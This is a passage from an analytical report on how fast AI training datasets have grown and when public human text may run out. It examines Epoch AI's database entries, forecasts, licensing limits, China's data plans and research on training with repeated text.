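| Our World in Data | Language | since 2010 | 0.48 | 3 | 7.6 months |
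| Epoch AI, latest | Language | 2010 to August 2025 | 0.57 | 3.7 | 6.4 months |

The 2022 estimate is the lowest mainly because it covers two decades of slow growth that the others leave out. The remaining language estimates all start in 2010, yet 3.7 is well above the interval that Villalobos and colleagues calculated, which corresponds to factors of 1.9 to 3.0. Such an interval accounts for chance in which systems of a given kind were sampled, but not for different decisions about which kinds to include.

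### One line through every domain

The estimate that training data doubles every nine to ten months comes from fitting a single trend line to datasets measured in different units, including words, images and timesteps, although Our World in Data itself limits direct comparisons to systems in the same domain.

A trend line fitted to vision and language systems together can show growth when only the mix of systems has changed. Suppose that throughout a decade every vision system trained on a million images and every language system on a billion words. If language systems rose from 20 to 80 percent of new systems over that decade, the average base-10 logarithm of dataset size would rise from 6.6 to 8.4. The fitted line would show growth of 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, or about 50 percent annually.

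The choice of unit also affects growth rates pooled across domains. It does not affect the rate within one domain, because counting text in tokens instead of words, for example, multiplies every dataset's size by the same factor. In a pooled chart, a smaller unit for text raises only the language systems, so the trend line gets steeper if they become more common over time. A pooled rate is a fair average of the domains' own rates only when the mix of systems stays roughly constant. The mix has changed, so the language rates are the ones to examine.

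### Testing the figure of 3.7

Epoch AI's table lists 199 models with their publication dates and dataset sizes, so anyone can refit the line. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. On the full table it gives 0.56 OOM a year, which is a factor of 3.7. The published figure is thus a correct summary of this table, but the result changes a good deal with the selection:

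| Models included | Number | OOM a year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, September 2010 to August 2025 | 199 | 0.56 | 3.7 |
| Only those up to the end of 2022 | 145 | 0.45 | 2.8 |
| Only those up to the end of 2024 | 185 | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| Only those from 2018 onwards | 154 | 0.76 | 5.7 |
| All except those trained on two small benchmark collections | 177 | 0.51 | 3.2 |
| All except those with under 10 million data points | 162 | 0.43 | 2.7 |

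The two benchmark collections are the Penn Treebank, with about 930,000 words of training text, and WikiText-2, with about 2 million. Researchers used them to compare network designs, and a design that set a new record counted as notable even if it was trained on very little text. Of the table's 40 models from 2015 to 2018, 17 used one of these collections, and another five had fewer than 5 million data points. The table's only model after 2020 with so little training data is a Microsoft code generator from 2023.

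A cluster of tiny datasets in the middle of the period, followed by almost none, lowers the left side of the line but not the right, which makes it too steep. Removing the 22 models trained on the two collections lowers the growth factor from 3.7 to 3.2. Removing all datasets below 10 million data points lowers it to 2.7, close to the estimate from large language models alone. But that cutoff makes the line too flat, because most small datasets are early ones and removing them raises its left end.

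The additional models also change a finding from 2022. In Epoch AI's first sample, nearly all notable language systems after 2016 were trained on more than 100 million words. In the later table, about a third of the models from 2017 to 2020 (23 of 68) fall below that level. The first sample had missed the small datasets that were still in use after 2016.

The spread of sizes in individual years explains the steep line better than any single fit:

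| Year | Models | Smallest | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 8 | 6,200 | 500 million | 42 billion |
| 2017 | 16 | 90,000 | 2 million | 130 billion |
| 2020 | 18 | 930,000 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| 2022 | 24 | 100 million | 350 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| 2024 | 19 | 1.5 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 18 trillion |

Between 2017 and 2024, the median dataset grew nearly 4 million-fold, or 8.7 times a year, while the largest grew only 138-fold, or about 2 times a year. The largest dataset in the table was over a million times the size of the smallest in 2017, but only 12 times in 2024. Most of the fitted growth came from typical notable models catching up with the largest ones. They can catch up only once, so a growth rate of 3.7 times a year is a poor basis for projecting beyond 2025.

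### How fast the largest datasets grew

The largest datasets matter most for the question of supply, because they will reach the limit first. OpenAI assembled 499 billion tokens for GPT-3 in May 2020, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025. This is a 72-fold increase in 4.9 years:

72^(1/4.9) ≈ 2.4

If dataset size had grown by a factor of 3.7 a year from GPT-3 onward, it would have reached about 310 trillion tokens by the same date, nearly nine times the size of Qwen3's dataset.

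The factor of 2.4 is also weak because it depends on just two models. OpenAI drew only about 238 billion distinct tokens from GPT-3's pool, and starting from that number raises the rate to 2.8. Starting from an earlier model lowers the rate. Epoch AI's table lists GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, at 390 billion words, slightly more than GPT-3. From GNMT to Qwen3 the increase is 92-fold in 8.6 years, or 1.7 times a year. The largest datasets hardly grew between 2016 and 2020 and then grew quickly, so the average rate depends on the period measured.

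Growth of 2.4 times a year is a little above the 2.1 that the square-root rule predicts when compute grows 4.4 times a year. Developers can exceed the prediction by training on more tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of short findings, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models have about 20 times the ratio that Chinchilla's developers recommended, which comes to some 400 tokens per active parameter. If the same rise applied to all models, the square-root rule would give

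√(4.4 × 3.1) ≈ 3.7

times as much data each year. The match with the published rate is probably luck, because that rate averages fifteen years and this ratio covers about three. But it does show that growth near 3.7 is possible for a few years while developers are moving to much higher ratios.

### Words, tokens and other units in the same column

Epoch AI's rule is to record language data in words, but its table follows the rule only for some models. AI21 Labs trained Jurassic-1 on 300 billion tokens, as DeepMind did Gopher, but the table lists 220 billion for Jurassic-1 and 300 billion for Gopher. It lists GPT-3 in words (370 billion) and Llama 3 in tokens (15 trillion). Meta trained all sizes of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, but the table lists 1.5 trillion data points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2 trillion for the 70-billion one.

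The mixture can reverse a ranking. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, at 7 trillion, ranks just above Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, at 6.8 trillion, even though Nvidia used 9 trillion tokens and Alibaba used 7 trillion.

Nemotron-4, from 14 June 2024, is also the last model in the table whose dataset size is clearly given in words. Epoch AI revised its guidance on dataset sizes five days later, and all later models with public token counts are listed in tokens. In a separate table of open models, made for comparing tokens per parameter, Epoch AI has converted most of the older entries to tokens. That table lists both versions of Llama 2 at 2 trillion tokens and Nemotron-4 at 9 trillion.

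If every size from 2023 onwards were in tokens and every earlier one in words, converting them all to one unit would lower the fitted growth factor only from 3.7 to about 3.6. The table compares GPT-3 in words with Qwen3 in tokens, which gives growth of 2.5 times a year instead of the 2.4 from using one unit. Over a single year, the same mismatch could put a comparison off by a third.

Some entries in the language table count something other than text. The table includes models that learn from images and text together, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which is listed at 400 million image-caption pairs. If a typical caption has ten words, CLIP learned from about 4 billion words, and its entry would be ten times as large.

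### Checking entries against their compute

Rearranging the usual compute formula gives a quick test of any entry for which the database also has compute and parameters:

tokens processed ≈ training compute / (6 × active parameters)

Meta's multilingual model XGLM has 7.5 billion parameters, and the table lists its training compute as 2.2 × 10²² FLOP and its dataset size as 1.7 billion data points. The formula implies that XGLM trained on about 490 billion tokens, which would take more than 200 passes over that dataset. The listed dataset size is almost certainly wrong, and the error is far too large for a difference in units to explain.

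Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models*, a 2025 copy of part of the database with the staff's working notes, contains a larger discrepancy. It lists 9,000 trillion tokens for Cosmos, Nvidia's family of video models, 250 times the size of Qwen3's dataset. The estimated compute for the listed 14-billion-parameter model would be enough to train on only about 73 trillion tokens. Nvidia's figure covers the whole family's data and counts video tokens, a unit used nowhere else on the chart. Epoch AI marks this record "unverified", and its 2024 rules excluded records with that label from the database's view of notable systems.

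The same notes show that the evidence for a record can be weak. Saudi Aramco's Metabrain held first place in the language table for about three weeks in March 2024, with 7 trillion data points. That figure comes from a news report, which said the data came from more than 90 years of company history. It's unclear whether the data points were words, sensor readings or something else. Epoch AI multiplied the figure by the reported number of parameters to estimate the compute, so that estimate depends on it too. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that searches for mathematical constructions, has a dataset size of zero because its developers used an existing language model without further training. It therefore can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis.

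To catch mistakes, Epoch AI's 2024 database guide has reviewers check whether the model in a new entry is much larger or smaller than its peers, and staff do occasional spot checks. Reviewers aren't required to repeat the whole calculation, though a quick comparison with the formula would have caught the XGLM error.

### GPT-2, GPT-4 and gpt-oss

Uncertainty is greatest for some of OpenAI's best-known models. Published sizes for GPT-2's training dataset are 4 billion tokens (Our World in Data), 8 billion words (Epoch AI's worked example) and 11 billion data points (Epoch AI's table). The two Epoch AI figures agree if the one in the table is in tokens. In that case, the training data grew about 47-fold in tokens from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Using Our World in Data's figure for GPT-2 would give 125-fold growth, and using the table's figures, which mix units, would give 34-fold.

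For GPT-4, Our World in Data gives almost 13 trillion tokens and Epoch AI 4.9 trillion words. Both go back to the same unofficial reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Epoch AI assumes that the 13 trillion tokens include two passes over the data and that nearly all of it was text:

13 trillion × 0.75 / 2 ≈ 4.9 trillion words

The larger number is therefore the amount of text processed, and the smaller one is the dataset size. Our World in Data also says that GPT-4's training data was over 2,000 times as long as the English Wikipedia. The ratio is about 1,070 if each word is counted only once, as it should be in the site's own chart.

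Epoch AI labels the GPT-4 record "speculative" because its compute estimate relies on secondhand reports of the training time and hardware. The label allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that puts the dataset between 160 billion and 150 trillion words, a range that runs from less than GPT-3's dataset to more than any developer has reported for text. The dataset size may be less uncertain than the compute estimate.

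The largest entry in the language table is gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights that OpenAI released in August 2025. The table gives it 150 trillion data points, over four times as many as Qwen3. OpenAI itself reports only "trillions of tokens". The number seems to come from the compute. A second copy of the model's documentation by OpenAI gives 5.13 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI puts the training compute at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

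4.9 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 5.13 × 10⁹) ≈ 159 trillion tokens

The compute is itself an estimate, because OpenAI reports that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors but does not give the utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, those hours yield about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the processors worked with 16-bit numbers, which corresponds to 97 trillion tokens. With 8-bit numbers, both figures double, to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 194 trillion tokens. Some of the hours may also have gone to later stages of training, which would lower both token counts.

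Even if the total is correct, it might not be the dataset size, since five passes over 30 trillion tokens would take the same compute as one pass over 150 trillion. The table lists 23 trillion data points for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same release, although OpenAI describes one text dataset for both. If the two models shared that dataset, at least one of the entries is wrong. Removing the larger model's entry only lowers the fitted rate from 3.7 to 3.6. But including it would quadruple the record dataset size, so anyone measuring growth from the largest datasets should leave it out.

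This confusion between distinct and processed data is hard to resolve from Epoch AI's database, which in November 2026 listed the number of passes over the training data for only 809 of its 3,731 models, or 22 percent.

### What developers disclose

Many developers of the largest models publish no dataset size. Of the ten models with the most training compute in the 2025 copy of the database, eight have no entry for it:

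| Model | Developer | Dataset size in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | none |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | none |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | none |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | none |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | none |
| Grok-2 | xAI | none |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 8.35 trillion tokens (speculative) |
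| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | none |

Only Meta's number comes from a technical report. Epoch AI estimated Doubao-pro's from an unconfirmed claim that ByteDance had 500 terabytes of data and used about a tenth of it, converting those 50 terabytes at 167 million tokens per gigabyte.

Epoch AI labels its Grok-3 record "confident" even though the dataset size is missing, because the label covers only the fields that have a value. Epoch AI also omits models from a chart if it has no estimate for the quantity shown, so Gemini and Claude are missing from the training data chart, with nothing to mark their absence.

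Disclosure varies within companies as well as between them. Anthropic has no model in the language table. Google has published no dataset size for the Gemini models listed, but it has for its smaller open models, reporting 13 trillion tokens for Gemma 2 in June 2024 and 14 trillion for Gemma 3 in March 2025. OpenAI described each of GPT-3's data sources in 2020 but gave no dataset size for gpt-oss in 2025. xAI withheld the size of Grok-1's dataset, so the 6.2 trillion in the table is another estimate from compute.

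Since 2023, the data points at the upper end of the language chart have therefore come mostly from Meta and Chinese developers. Alibaba's series is the cleanest, because the company reports regularly and in a consistent unit. Its main models were trained on 3 trillion tokens in November 2023, 7 trillion in June 2024, 18 trillion in September 2024 and 36 trillion in April 2025. That is a 12-fold increase in 17 months, or almost sixfold a year, though Alibaba started well below the largest datasets of the time. The training data for Google's Gemma models, by contrast, grew by 8 percent in nine months.

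The largest sizes that developers had reported by mid-February 2026 were these:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | about 30.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | 25 trillion |

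These totals are training tokens, which may include repeats, and two of them, including Meta's 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, mix text with images. Meta reports about 22 trillion for the larger Llama 4 Maverick, while Epoch AI's table lists 30 trillion for each Llama 4 model. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by taking an earlier model, which had been trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, and training it on about 15 trillion more of text and images. If any of the later data repeated the earlier text, the total includes fewer than 30.5 trillion distinct tokens.

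No leading open model released in the ten months after April 2025 had a larger disclosed dataset than Qwen3. Zhipu AI increased its dataset from 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, but this was growth by a factor of only about 1.5 per year. Growth in disclosed datasets had thus slowed to well below every published estimate of the rate since 2010. Ten months is a short time, however, and developers that don't disclose their dataset sizes may have kept expanding them or stopped earlier.

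## 2022 to 2026: forecasts of when public human text will run out

The largest disclosed datasets grew little after April 2025. One possible reason is a shortage of text. Since 2022, researchers have tried to forecast when text will run out. They compare the stock of usable text, which grows by a few percent a year, with the size of the largest training dataset, which has grown much faster. Text "runs out" when a single training run would use the whole stock. Developers can train on the same text again after that date, but the supply of new text can then grow only as fast as people write.

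### The 2022 forecast

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues made separate estimates for text of any quality, high-quality text and images. For text of any quality they used five methods:

| Method | Stock in words |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 96 trillion |
| Indexed websites | 221 trillion |
| Popular platforms | 441 trillion |
| Number of internet users | 2,010 trillion |
| Recorded speech | 146,000 trillion |

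Combining the five gave a central estimate of 741 trillion words, with a 90 percent interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. The researchers trusted the high end of this range least. They thought a company like Google could probably obtain about 100 trillion words, and all the technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. They thought reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's phone calls and text messages.

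High-quality text meant text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, Wikipedia's editing or readers' votes. About half of the text in three well-known training collections came from the web, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text exists in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these sources would supply 30 to 50 percent of the largest possible high-quality dataset. They estimated that this dataset would contain 9 trillion words, with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Their estimate of usable web text therefore depended on the amount of curated text, regardless of how much more text the web contained.

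The estimate for images, 4.4 trillion, comes from combining an outside estimate with the number of pictures and videos posted on popular platforms. The published interval, 8.1 to 23 trillion, excludes that figure, so its lower end is probably a misprint for 0.81 trillion.

They projected demand in two ways. One extended the past growth of datasets, and the other applied the Chinchilla rule to the compute they expected developers to have. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, give these median dates, with 90 percent intervals:

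| Stock | Past growth continues | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024 (2023 to 2025) | 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Text of any quality | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

The forecast for high-quality text correctly predicted how fast datasets would grow but underestimated the supply of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, in April 2024, so datasets passed the estimated stock of 9 trillion words almost exactly on schedule. A year later, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 27 trillion words, three times the estimated stock. Some of that text may be machine-written, but the gap is too large for the 2022 estimate to be a real limit.

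Even in 2022, the forecasters thought a shortage of data was unlikely to significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They put the chance at about 20 percent, based on a poll of Epoch AI's staff.

### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

The 2024 revision starts from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages in Google's index using words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages. If a word appears on one page in a thousand, for example, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words and got a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. Common Crawl, by comparison, has 75 billion pages. They estimated that the indexed web contains 510 trillion tokens of text, or about 2,000 tokens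 a page.

Two adjustments turn this raw total into an effective stock, the amount of text that is useful for training:

effective stock = raw text × usable share × gain from repetition

The usable share is 10 to 40 percent, because much of the web is too poor or too repetitive to train on. The gain from repetition is a factor of 2 to 5, because a model can make several passes over the same text and still learn from it. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

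510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 330 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues round the effective stock to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Taking both adjustments at their low ends and then at their high ends gives a range of 102 to 1,020 trillion. These two judgements alone can produce a range as wide as the published interval, without counting uncertainty about the number of pages.

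The estimated stock of usable text grew roughly 30-fold between versions, from about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text in the 2022 version to about 300 trillion, mostly because the forecasters revised their view of what text was usable. Penedo and colleagues had found in 2023 that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections do. The number of books and papers therefore no longer limited the estimate, which rose about fivefold. Counting repeated use of the same text in training raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, the two changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, which is less than 300 trillion, but the factors are rounded.

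### When demand reaches the stock

The revision again uses two projections of demand for training data. The first assumes that demand keeps growing at its past rate of 2.4 times a year. The second applies the Chinchilla rule to a forecast of the largest training run's compute.

The two projections agree closely until about 2030, when the compute-based one slows because chips, electricity and money limit the growth of training runs. Villalobos and colleagues gave each projection equal weight. In the combined forecast, the median year in which a training run uses the whole stock is 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, for which the Chinchilla rule gives 408 trillion tokens. This is somewhat above the headline estimate of the stock, 300 trillion, but well within its interval.

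Training on more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter brings forward the date when public human text runs out. Five times that ratio moves the median forecast to 2027. At 100 times, a training run would have used the whole stock by 2025. Disclosed datasets did not grow that fast, and the largest of 2025 had about 40 trillion tokens.

### A simple projection

A rough version of the forecast needs only a starting dataset D₀, a stock S and a growth factor g. The dataset reaches the stock when D₀ × gᵗ = S, so the number of years is

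t = ln(S/D₀) / ln(g)

Qwen3, released in late April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If training datasets grow from that size by a factor of 2.4 a year, they would reach a stock of 300 trillion tokens in ln(300/36)/ln(2.4) = 2.12/0.875, or about 2.4 years.

| Effective stock | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | June 2026 | February 2026 |
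| 300 trillion | September 2027 | December 2026 |
| 600 trillion | July 2028 | June 2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | February 2029 | November 2027 |

Doubling the stock from 300 to 600 trillion tokens delays the date by only 9.5 months at the lower growth rate and 6.4 months at the higher one. These delays equal the time datasets take to double at each rate, because a stock twice as large lasts for one more doubling. If the stock itself grew by 10 percent a year, the September 2027 date would be less than four months later.

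The growth factor has a much larger effect. If training datasets grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, roughly the recent pace of Zhipu AI's GLM models, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in July 2030.

The effective stock of 300 trillion tokens includes the gain from repeating text. Only about 100 trillion usable tokens are distinct, so the dates for 100 trillion in the first row of the table are also roughly when developers would run out of new text and have to start repeating what they have.

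### The forecast in late 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its 2024 forecast. Its summary still gave the same figures in May 2026. In August, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate that public human text would run out within six years, which matches the end of the original window in 2032.

The forecast window has now opened, but disclosed datasets are much smaller than the simple projection. Growth of 2.4 times a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would have produced a dataset of about 73 trillion by mid-February 2026, and growth of 3.7 times a year, one of about 103 trillion. The largest dataset reported by then had about 40 trillion. Unless an undisclosed dataset is much larger, the dates in the table are too early. Scarce text could explain the slow growth, but so could developers having better uses for their compute, and dataset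 sizes alone are not enough to tell which.

Epoch AI has also estimated that the data available by 2030, including images, video and audio, will be equivalent to 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens. The top of that range is 67 times the 300 trillion tokens in the text forecast, but it would delay exhaustion by less than five years if training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year.

### Closed websites, copyright and licences

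All these estimates count text that exists, whether or not a developer may use it. Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages, to stay away, or block them. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes an "already-measurable decrease" in the openness and availability of online information. Macpherson and Tumadóttir work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, which campaign for an open web. They blame both AI companies that ignore owners' requests or disguise their crawlers and owners who respond with blocks, licences and lawsuits.

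By the same arithmetic, losing a tenth of the stock would bring the exhaustion date forward by about six weeks at 2.4-fold annual growth, and losing half would bring it forward by 9.5 months. But Macpherson and Tumadóttir point to research showing that owners are more likely to hold back valuable content. If only a fifth of web text is usable, sites with a tenth of all the text could hold half of the usable text.

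A block does not remove the copies that developers and archives already have, so it mainly affects new text. Old pages also disappear on their own, and studies cited by Villalobos and colleagues find that between 2 and 16 percent of web links stop working each year. This may help explain why the size of Google's index fluctuated over a decade without a clear upward trend, although Google may also have chosen to limit its size.

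Copyright law has so far affected how developers obtain text more than whether they can train on it. According to *Is It Legal for AI to Train on Your Data?* (2026), a guide from The AI Downside, a website that documents harms from AI, US courts through 2025 mostly treated training as fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright holder. The source of the copies still mattered, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. Whether training is fair use remains unsettled, because the answer also depends on whether a model harms the market for the original work, which courts decide case by case. In the European Union, rights holders can opt out of text mining with a machine-readable notice.

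Developers can pay to license text, but an exclusive licence makes it available to only one of them, so they do not all have the same stock to draw on. A company with good licences could keep enlarging its dataset after its competitors have run out of text.

### Machine-written pages, old books and private text

Language models now add large amounts of text to the web. Counts of pages or tokens include this text, so the total stock can grow while the human-written part does not. Training on model-written text can also make a model worse under some conditions. Drawing on reporting by 404 Media, Toohey (2026) describes one response in *AI companies are buying up old books*. ISBNdb, a book-database company, offers AI developers printed books from before 2022, in lots of 1,000 to 1 million, because people must have written them.

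At an assumed 100,000 tokens each, a million books would add only 100 billion tokens, equal to 0.3 percent of Qwen3's training data. Their value would have to come from their quality and from certainty about who wrote them.

Paying people to write new text is possible but very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

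Private text is a much larger reserve. The amount on closed platforms was estimated by dividing each platform's text by its share of web traffic. Facebook, for example, has about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6 percent of traffic, which implies nearly 3,000 trillion tokens for all platforms. The same calculation for Reddit implies only 140 trillion. The average of four such estimates was 760 trillion, but it is very rough because the highest estimate was 21 times the lowest.

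Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, averaging 5.66 words each. Villalobos and colleagues convert this to 4.5 tokens a message, or 165 trillion tokens a year. They should have divided by 0.8 words per token instead of multiplying, which gives 7.1 tokens a message and about 258 trillion a year. The error hardly affects their conclusion. Adding text from platforms and messages to web text could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, which they estimate would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half.

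The 2024 paper "Will we run out of data?" argues that developers probably won't use most non-public text. Training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits, and much of the text is of low quality. It is also split among competing companies, so no single training run is likely to include all of it.

### The shortage of Chinese text

Chinese developers face a shortage of public text in their own language sooner. Stan cites the internet tracker W3Techs, which estimates that 1.3 percent of web content is in Chinese, 49 percent in English, 6 percent in Spanish and 5 percent in Japanese. If the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens divides in the same proportions, about 4 trillion are in Chinese and 147 trillion in English. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on nine times the estimated Chinese stock, so most of its data probably came from other languages or from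 outside the open web.

The share is low partly because much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share data with outside developers. Sinolytics, a consultancy, notes that Tencent and ByteDance, which own these two platforms, can train on data from their own networks, while small companies have trouble getting any. It adds that Party ideology narrows what the press and the public can say, and that the government keeps most administrative data closed, including many court documents. Chinese publishers have also begun to ban AI training on their work, according to Stan.

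The government's main response is a plan to build high-quality datasets for industry by the end of 2028. The National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, published a draft in April 2026 and the final version on 8 June. The draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026) covers about two dozen fields, from farming and health care to self-driving vehicles and robots. It calls for:

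- more labelling of data by experts, building on pilot schemes in seven cities;
- wider use of public data, simulations and machine-generated data;
- markets where companies can buy and sell datasets;
- an "appropriate" expansion of fair use under copyright law.

The draft's target for 2028 is "a number of" datasets that have proved useful in practice, with no figure given. Jiang (2026) reports in *The world faces an AI data crunch* that the June plan also covers images, audio and video for training agents and robots.

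China's high-quality datasets totalled 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, over 60 percent more than three months earlier, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Nearly all of this must be images, video, measurements and other non-text data. At Epoch AI's rate of 167 million Mandarin words per gigabyte, 1,565 petabytes of text would hold about 260,000 trillion words, hundreds of times the estimated text of the entire indexed web. Some of the growth may come from organisations registering data they already had.

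The plan therefore addresses a different shortage from the one Epoch AI forecasts. It could help developers build systems for factories and hospitals, but would do much less for a language model that needs trillions of words of ordinary Chinese. Broader fair use and more open public records would help provide that text, if the government follows through on them.

This distinction may also explain why observers disagree about China's position. Stan calls data a bottleneck, whereas Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, reports the view that data is a "more winnable" contest for China than one in which the United States restricts Chinese access to technology. Both can be true, since a country can have plenty of industrial data but too little open text.

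In October 2026 the Chinese government added a national company, China National Data Group, to develop the country's data resources (China Daily, *New data group to boost digital economy, AI*, 2026). Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, sees a further purpose in the wider programme, linking its central management of datasets to social control and national security. If Hoffman is right, developers may not get access to the data the government collects.

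### Disputed assumptions

The usable share of 10 to 40 percent reflects a judgement about how much low-quality text a model can tolerate, and a better filter or a different purpose could change that share. The page count also depends on the source. Villalobos and colleagues used result counts from Google's API, which are about twice as large as those on its ordinary search page.

The usual reply, that such choices barely move the date, depends on datasets growing quickly. Across the whole range from 10 to 40 percent, the date moves by 19 months if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, but by 3.4 years if they grow only 1.5-fold, so the quality threshold matters much more when growth is slow.

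Another objection is that text does not run out, because models can train on the same page repeatedly. The forecast includes the gain from repetition but caps it at a factor of five. If better training methods raised the cap to 20, the upper estimate of the stock would quadruple, which would again add 19 months at 2.4-fold annual growth.

A developer that has used all the text can also put its extra compute into a larger model. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute before progress levels off. Progress would level off because, under the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would remove only the loss caused by limited model size, which is about half of the avoidable loss. To reduce the other half, developers would need to train models that learn more from the existing text, or find a substitute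 for it.

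## 2023 to 2026: repeating text and training on machine-written text

A developer that runs short of new human text can train on the same text again or have an existing model write more. Only the machine-written text increases the dataset size, because repeated data points are counted once. If a developer makes ten passes over 1 billion tokens, the dataset size is 1 billion. If a model instead rewrites the text nine times and the developer makes one pass over all ten versions, the dataset size is about 10 billion, although the facts in the text and the compute used to train on it are about the same.

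### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much worse models perform when trained on repeated text instead of new text. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on portions of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In one set of experiments, they kept model size and total tokens fixed and varied the amount of distinct text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

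To describe the decline, they put an effective number of tokens, D′, into the Chinchilla formula in place of the number processed:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of passes. R*, which was about 15 in the experiments, sets how quickly repeated text becomes less useful. The first pass counts in full, and each further pass adds less than the one before.

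For 100 billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

4 passes: 100 billion × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15))] = 372 billion

40 passes: 100 billion × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−39/15))] = 1,489 billion

With 4 passes over 100 billion distinct tokens, the model processes 400 billion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 372 billion new ones. With 40 passes, it processes 4 trillion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 1.5 trillion new ones. The fourth pass adds 85 percent as much as a pass over new text, and the fortieth adds 8 percent. Repetition can never add up to more than 16 times the distinct text. The 2024 forecast of text supply assumed that repetition multiplies the useful stock by at most five. Under this formula, a fivefold increase takes between five and six passes.

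A similar formula describes models that are too large for their text. Extra parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens, so Muennighoff and colleagues recommend spending most additional compute on more passes over the same text. In a test with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the model they recommended had 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule called for and reached a lower loss.

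### Where the formula is too optimistic

Under the formula, another pass over the data never raises the predicted loss. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times overfits, and its loss rises. The formula badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes, so the figure above for 40 passes is probably too high. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 team excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

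Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the problem by measuring the value directly. They trained models of each size on increasing amounts of new text, and then looked up how much new text would give the same loss as a run with repetition:

value of a repeated token = (equivalent new tokens − distinct tokens) / repeated tokens

A value of 1 means that repeated text is as good as new text. In the second pass, the value was between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half at roughly

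2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes, where training tokens include repeats. This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300, the highest ratio they tested. The 2023 formula reaches the same point only after about 25 passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare did worse than a single pass over the same text, a result that the older formula cannot produce. Their main experiments used models with no more than 361 million parameters, however, so the exact numbers may not hold for large ones.

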